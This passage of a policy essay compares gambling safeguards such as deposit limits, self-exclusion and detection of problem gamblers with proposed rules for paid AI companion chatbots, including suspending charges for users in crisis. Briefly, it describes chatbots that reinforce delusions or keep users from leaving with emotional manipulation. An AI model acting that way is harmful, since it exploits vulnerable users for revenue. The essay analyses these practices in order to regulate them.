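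Cutting off access makes more sense in gambling than with chatbots. The Gambling Commission's guidance gives the example of a customer who tells the operator about a recent bereavement, and suggests that operators end the relationship immediately if there are significant concerns. A chatbot company that did the same could abandon someone in a crisis. Forced endings to calls on premium-rate phone lines carry the same risk.

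China's new rules for companion services instead require a provider that detects suicidal intent to step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Keeping the conversation open can still be dangerous if the chatbot is reinforcing a delusion. In that case, the company could move the person to a safer model or a human counselor without charge.

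### Limits that gamblers choose

Spending limits do not require anyone to recognize distress, but voluntary ones have done little in trials. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) randomly assigned new customers of a Finnish gambling site to see either a prompt to set a deposit limit or no prompt, then followed 4,328 people who mainly played online slots. Of those prompted while registering, 45% set a limit, compared with 6.5% of those not prompted.

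Over 90 days, the prompts had no detectable effect on losses, even among the most active tenth of players. Half the sample gambled on no more than three days, so limits had little spending to restrain. Players could raise or remove their limits after a seven-day wait, and those who did lost more than those who kept their limits unchanged. Ivanova and colleagues suggest using such changes to identify people who need help. A companion app could use requests to raise a spending limit the same way.

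Getting people to choose lower limits may not be enough to reduce their spending either. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, invited 45,000 customers of the betting company bet365 to set a deposit limit, and 1,731 did. Those who typed an amount into a blank box set limits about 46% lower than those who chose from the usual menu, which included very high amounts. The blank-box group deposited an average of £361 over 30 days, compared with £446 for the menu group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

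A second trial at bet365 tested ways to strengthen customers' commitment, such as asking them to share advice for another gambler. These methods had no significant effect on deposits and made customers less likely to set limits, according to Focus Gaming News' *GambleAware study finds safer gambling tools backfire*.

Britain has nevertheless made prompts compulsory. Since October 31, 2025, operators have had to ask customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit, according to Focus Gaming News' *New Gambling Commission measures on player deposits to come in to force*. Under the Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026), operators must offer limits on gross deposits from September 30, 2026. These limits count all the money a customer pays in. The prompt closely resembles one that Ivanova and colleagues tested, so it may lead many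 more customers to set limits without reducing losses much.

Offering a mild tool can also lead people to pass up a stronger one. In an online experiment with 6,049 British gamblers, the Behavioural Insights Team tested spending limits that banks might offer alongside a complete block on gambling payments. It warned that people already experiencing harm might choose the limit instead of the block. Someone close to quitting a companion app could likewise settle for a $50 monthly spending limit.

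### Limits that apply by default

Kansspelautoriteit's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026) reports much larger changes after the Netherlands made a limit the default. Since October 2024, the Dutch regulator has treated net deposits above €700 a month, or €300 for people aged 18 to 24, as a sign that a player can no longer afford to gamble. It expects the operator to block further deposits for the rest of the month unless the player can afford them.

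| Measure | Before October 2024 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Players above the deposit limit | 9.7% | 2.2% (March 2025) |
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
| Accounts losing more than €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of revenue from those accounts | 74% | 21% |
| Monthly searches for illegal gambling sites | 765,000 | 941,000 |

The timing and size of the changes suggest that the rules reduced large losses on individual accounts. The rules probably reduced people's total losses by less, because the average player had about 2.5 accounts and could deposit up to the limit on each. Licensed operators' revenue was only 16% lower in May 2025 than in September 2024, and a gambling tax increase in January may have contributed to the drop. The regulator later said the limit had probably caused a further rise in the number of accounts, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling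 figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*.

None of these figures measures debt, distress or addiction. Neither does *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling*, which studied sales by Finland's gambling monopoly from 2019 to 2022. It found that mandatory loss limits and reduced availability lowered total gambling without a matching rise in the monopoly's online sales. The researchers think harm probably fell too, but sales records cannot confirm that and do not include spending on foreign sites.

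Germany avoids the problem of multiple accounts by applying one €1,000 monthly deposit limit across all licensed gambling operators, as Forrest and McHale describe. Companion users could just as easily get around a limit on one app by moving to another. Apple or Google could set one spending limit for all the companion apps on a customer's account, although people could still pay on websites.

### Self-exclusion

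The evidence on self-exclusion comes closer to measuring harm. Britain's national scheme, GAMSTOP, had 614,738 people on its online register in July 2026, and more than half had chosen the maximum exclusion of five years, according to GAMSTOP (2026). In an evaluation by the research company Ipsos, described in SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025), three-quarters of users stopped gambling online after registering and almost half stopped gambling altogether. In GAMSTOP's annual review, 72% of users said they felt safer. But people who register have already decided to change, and some would have stopped anyway.

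*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review of the research, also reports fewer symptoms of problem gambling after self-exclusion. The same caution applies, since people often seek help when their gambling is at its worst.

Estimates of how often people get around a ban vary with the system and the research method. GAMSTOP reports that 8% of more than 4,600 users in the Ipsos evaluation had used unlicensed or illegal sites. In German research that Meyer cites, 26% of excluded people were still able to gamble, and 28% of the gambling halls in another study let excluded test players play. A woman interviewed for the Gambling Commission had two months left on her GAMSTOP ban when she searched for sites that would accept her.

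A companion app could let people block their own purchases and still chat. They would keep the character and the free messages, so blocking purchases should be an easier decision than deleting the app. They would also have less reason to look for a similar character elsewhere, though someone who wanted unlimited conversation might still do so.

### Companies that prefer not to notice

A company that loses revenue whenever it detects distress has a reason to detect less of it. Gambling in Germany shows how serious this problem can be. Operators must exclude anyone they have reason to believe is at risk of addiction or betting beyond their means, and online operators must run automated systems to spot early signs. Yet of 303,876 exclusion requests in 2024, only 3.2% came from operators or relatives, while the rest came from the players themselves.

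The rate was 0.7% in privately owned gambling halls, compared with 11.1% in casinos and 17.2% in lotteries, many of which are state-run. Meyer suspects a conflict of interest, because people with gambling problems supply much of the revenue. The comparison is imperfect because the data combine requests from operators and relatives, and casino staff may know their customers better.

Even so, gambling halls miss many cases. About 1.1 million people played German-style slot machines in 2023, and survey data suggest that 25.5% of them, or about 280,000 people, had a gambling disorder. Operators and relatives together requested only 563 exclusions through gambling halls that year, about one for every 500 people with a disorder. Another study that Meyer cites found that staff in these halls approached only 7% of players who behaved suspiciously. NL Times' *Study* (2024) reported that an evaluation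 using mystery shoppers in the Netherlands also found that many operators failed to help players who showed signs of addiction.

A chatbot company could defend weak detection on the more respectable ground that it reduces false alarms. In the example with 100,000 users, 85% of the revenue lost to suspensions came from people who were not in crisis. Making the software less sensitive would recover much of that money, but it would also miss more people in crisis.

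### Remedies for the incentive not to detect

Outsiders can audit billing more easily than most safety measures, because a charge leaves a record. Testers could open paid accounts, write as people in crisis and check whether they were charged for the next message. Some of the test messages should only hint at suicide, since a company could pass an audit that used only explicit statements and still miss most distress.

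Penalties need to be larger when missed cases are rarely discovered. If a person in crisis would have paid for 40 messages a night, suspending charges for 72 hours costs the company $6. If auditors found one missed case in 500, the fine would have to exceed $3,000 to make detection worthwhile for the company. The fine should apply to any case that a competent system would have caught, because penalizing only the cases the company knew about would give it a reason not to look for them.

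Regulators could also require companies to detect a minimum number of users in crisis. British gambling operators must check that the number of customers they contact about their gambling is at least in line with published problem gambling rates. Similarly, if 1% of a chatbot company's users were in crisis, the company could have to suspend charges for at least 1% of its users. But it could meet that target by choosing users who spend almost nothing, so the rule would work better if the chosen users also had to account for a minimum share of revenue.

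Another option is to make one manager personally responsible, as Britain has done for VIP schemes, which reward gambling companies' most valuable customers with bonuses and other perks. Since October 2020, a senior executive has had to oversee each scheme, and the operator has had to keep checking members for signs of harm. Membership had already fallen by 70% under pressure from the Gambling Commission before the rules took effect, and it was down by an estimated 90% in 2021, according to SBC News (2025). These figures measure only membership, so they do not show how much less those people lost or whether they were better off.

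Fixed triggers leave less to the company's judgment. An app might have to stop charging after three hours of conversation or $20 of spending in a day, whatever the person had written. Such a rule would miss someone who bought only 10 messages and described a plan to die, but it would catch many people who never mentioned their distress.

Capping what anyone can pay avoids the incentive. If an app that charged 5 cents a message had to make everything free after the first $1 each day, it would earn nothing after the 20th paid message. The company would lose a tenth of a cent on each message after that, whether or not it had noticed that the person was distressed. A customer who spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend would have needed about 27 years to do so under this cap, provided it also covered pictures and gifts.

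The company might respond to a daily spending cap by raising its prices or moving to subscriptions, and it could still earn money from a crisis until the user reached the cap. So a daily cap would work best alongside suspending charges for people who clearly describe a crisis. *Limit-setting in online gambling*, a comparison of European rules, similarly favors putting measures for everyone first and adding more targeted ones for people at risk.

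### Privacy, feigned distress and longer use

Software has to read everyone's conversations to find the 1% of users in crisis. Triggers based on hours of use or spending need much less personal information. A suspension also adds health information to a billing record, because a spouse or bank could infer from a gap in charges that something was wrong. The company could reduce this risk by storing only the dates of the suspension and deleting the reason. Banks and credit agencies cannot access Germany's gambling exclusion register, and the same rule would be sensible for suspension records.

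As with refunds, some people will pretend to be in crisis. Someone who usually buys 100 messages a day could save $15 over three days this way, although the replies would cost the company only 30 cents to compute. If the suspension covered only ordinary text messages, people couldn't get free pictures or coins by pretending. A human reviewer could contact anyone with repeated suspensions, but charges should stay off until they have talked, since repeated crises are common among people who are seriously ill. A spending trigger is hard to abuse because a person has to spend the money to reach it.

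The harder problem is that free messages could lengthen use, because suspending charges removes a visible price that restrains people when they may find it hard to stop. For someone in an acute crisis, a few long nights of use are probably an acceptable risk if the chatbot also encourages them to contact another person. For someone who has talked to it for six hours a day for months, the app could instead block purchases, keep the usual free allowance and let them choose a bedtime in advance. It could offer free messages beyond those limits only if they showed signs of crisis.

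Companies could test how much free access lengthens use by randomly giving flagged users either three or seven free days, then comparing the two groups' sleep, time with other people and well-being over the following months.

### Break reminders and laws on companions

Existing companion laws concentrate on reminders and crisis procedures, and barely mention payment.

| Place | Reminder | Who receives it | Rules on payment |
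|---|---|---|---|
| California | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human: at least every three hours | Users the operator knows are minors | None |
| New York | The user is not talking with a human: at the start, up to once a day, and at least every three hours | All users | None |
| China | How long the user has been talking: every two hours of continuous use | Users who show signs of excessive dependence | Parents can restrict minors' top-ups and spending |

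The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more, according to an analysis for the Legislature, but the final law does not. Few people will see the reminder, because it appears only after three hours of continuous use. Very few teenagers talk to ChatGPT for that long at a stretch, according to OpenAI. Someone who opens an app for 20 minutes ten times a day would never see the reminder.

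The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) took effect on November 5, 2025. Operators can face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The law's reminder that a companion is artificial reaches adults as well as minors, but most attached users already know this, and the reminder does not suggest a break.

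China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, go further. When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the service promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the interaction, so a chatbot that answers a goodbye with "one more thing" would probably break the rules. The rules also prohibit emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, which might cover some purchases. But the fines are small. Latham & Watkins report a maximum of about $30,000, even when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

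From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, which could help regulators judge whether suspending charges is necessary. If the state also required operators to report how much they charged those users in the following 72 hours, it would know how much companies earn from people they have already recognized as being in crisis.
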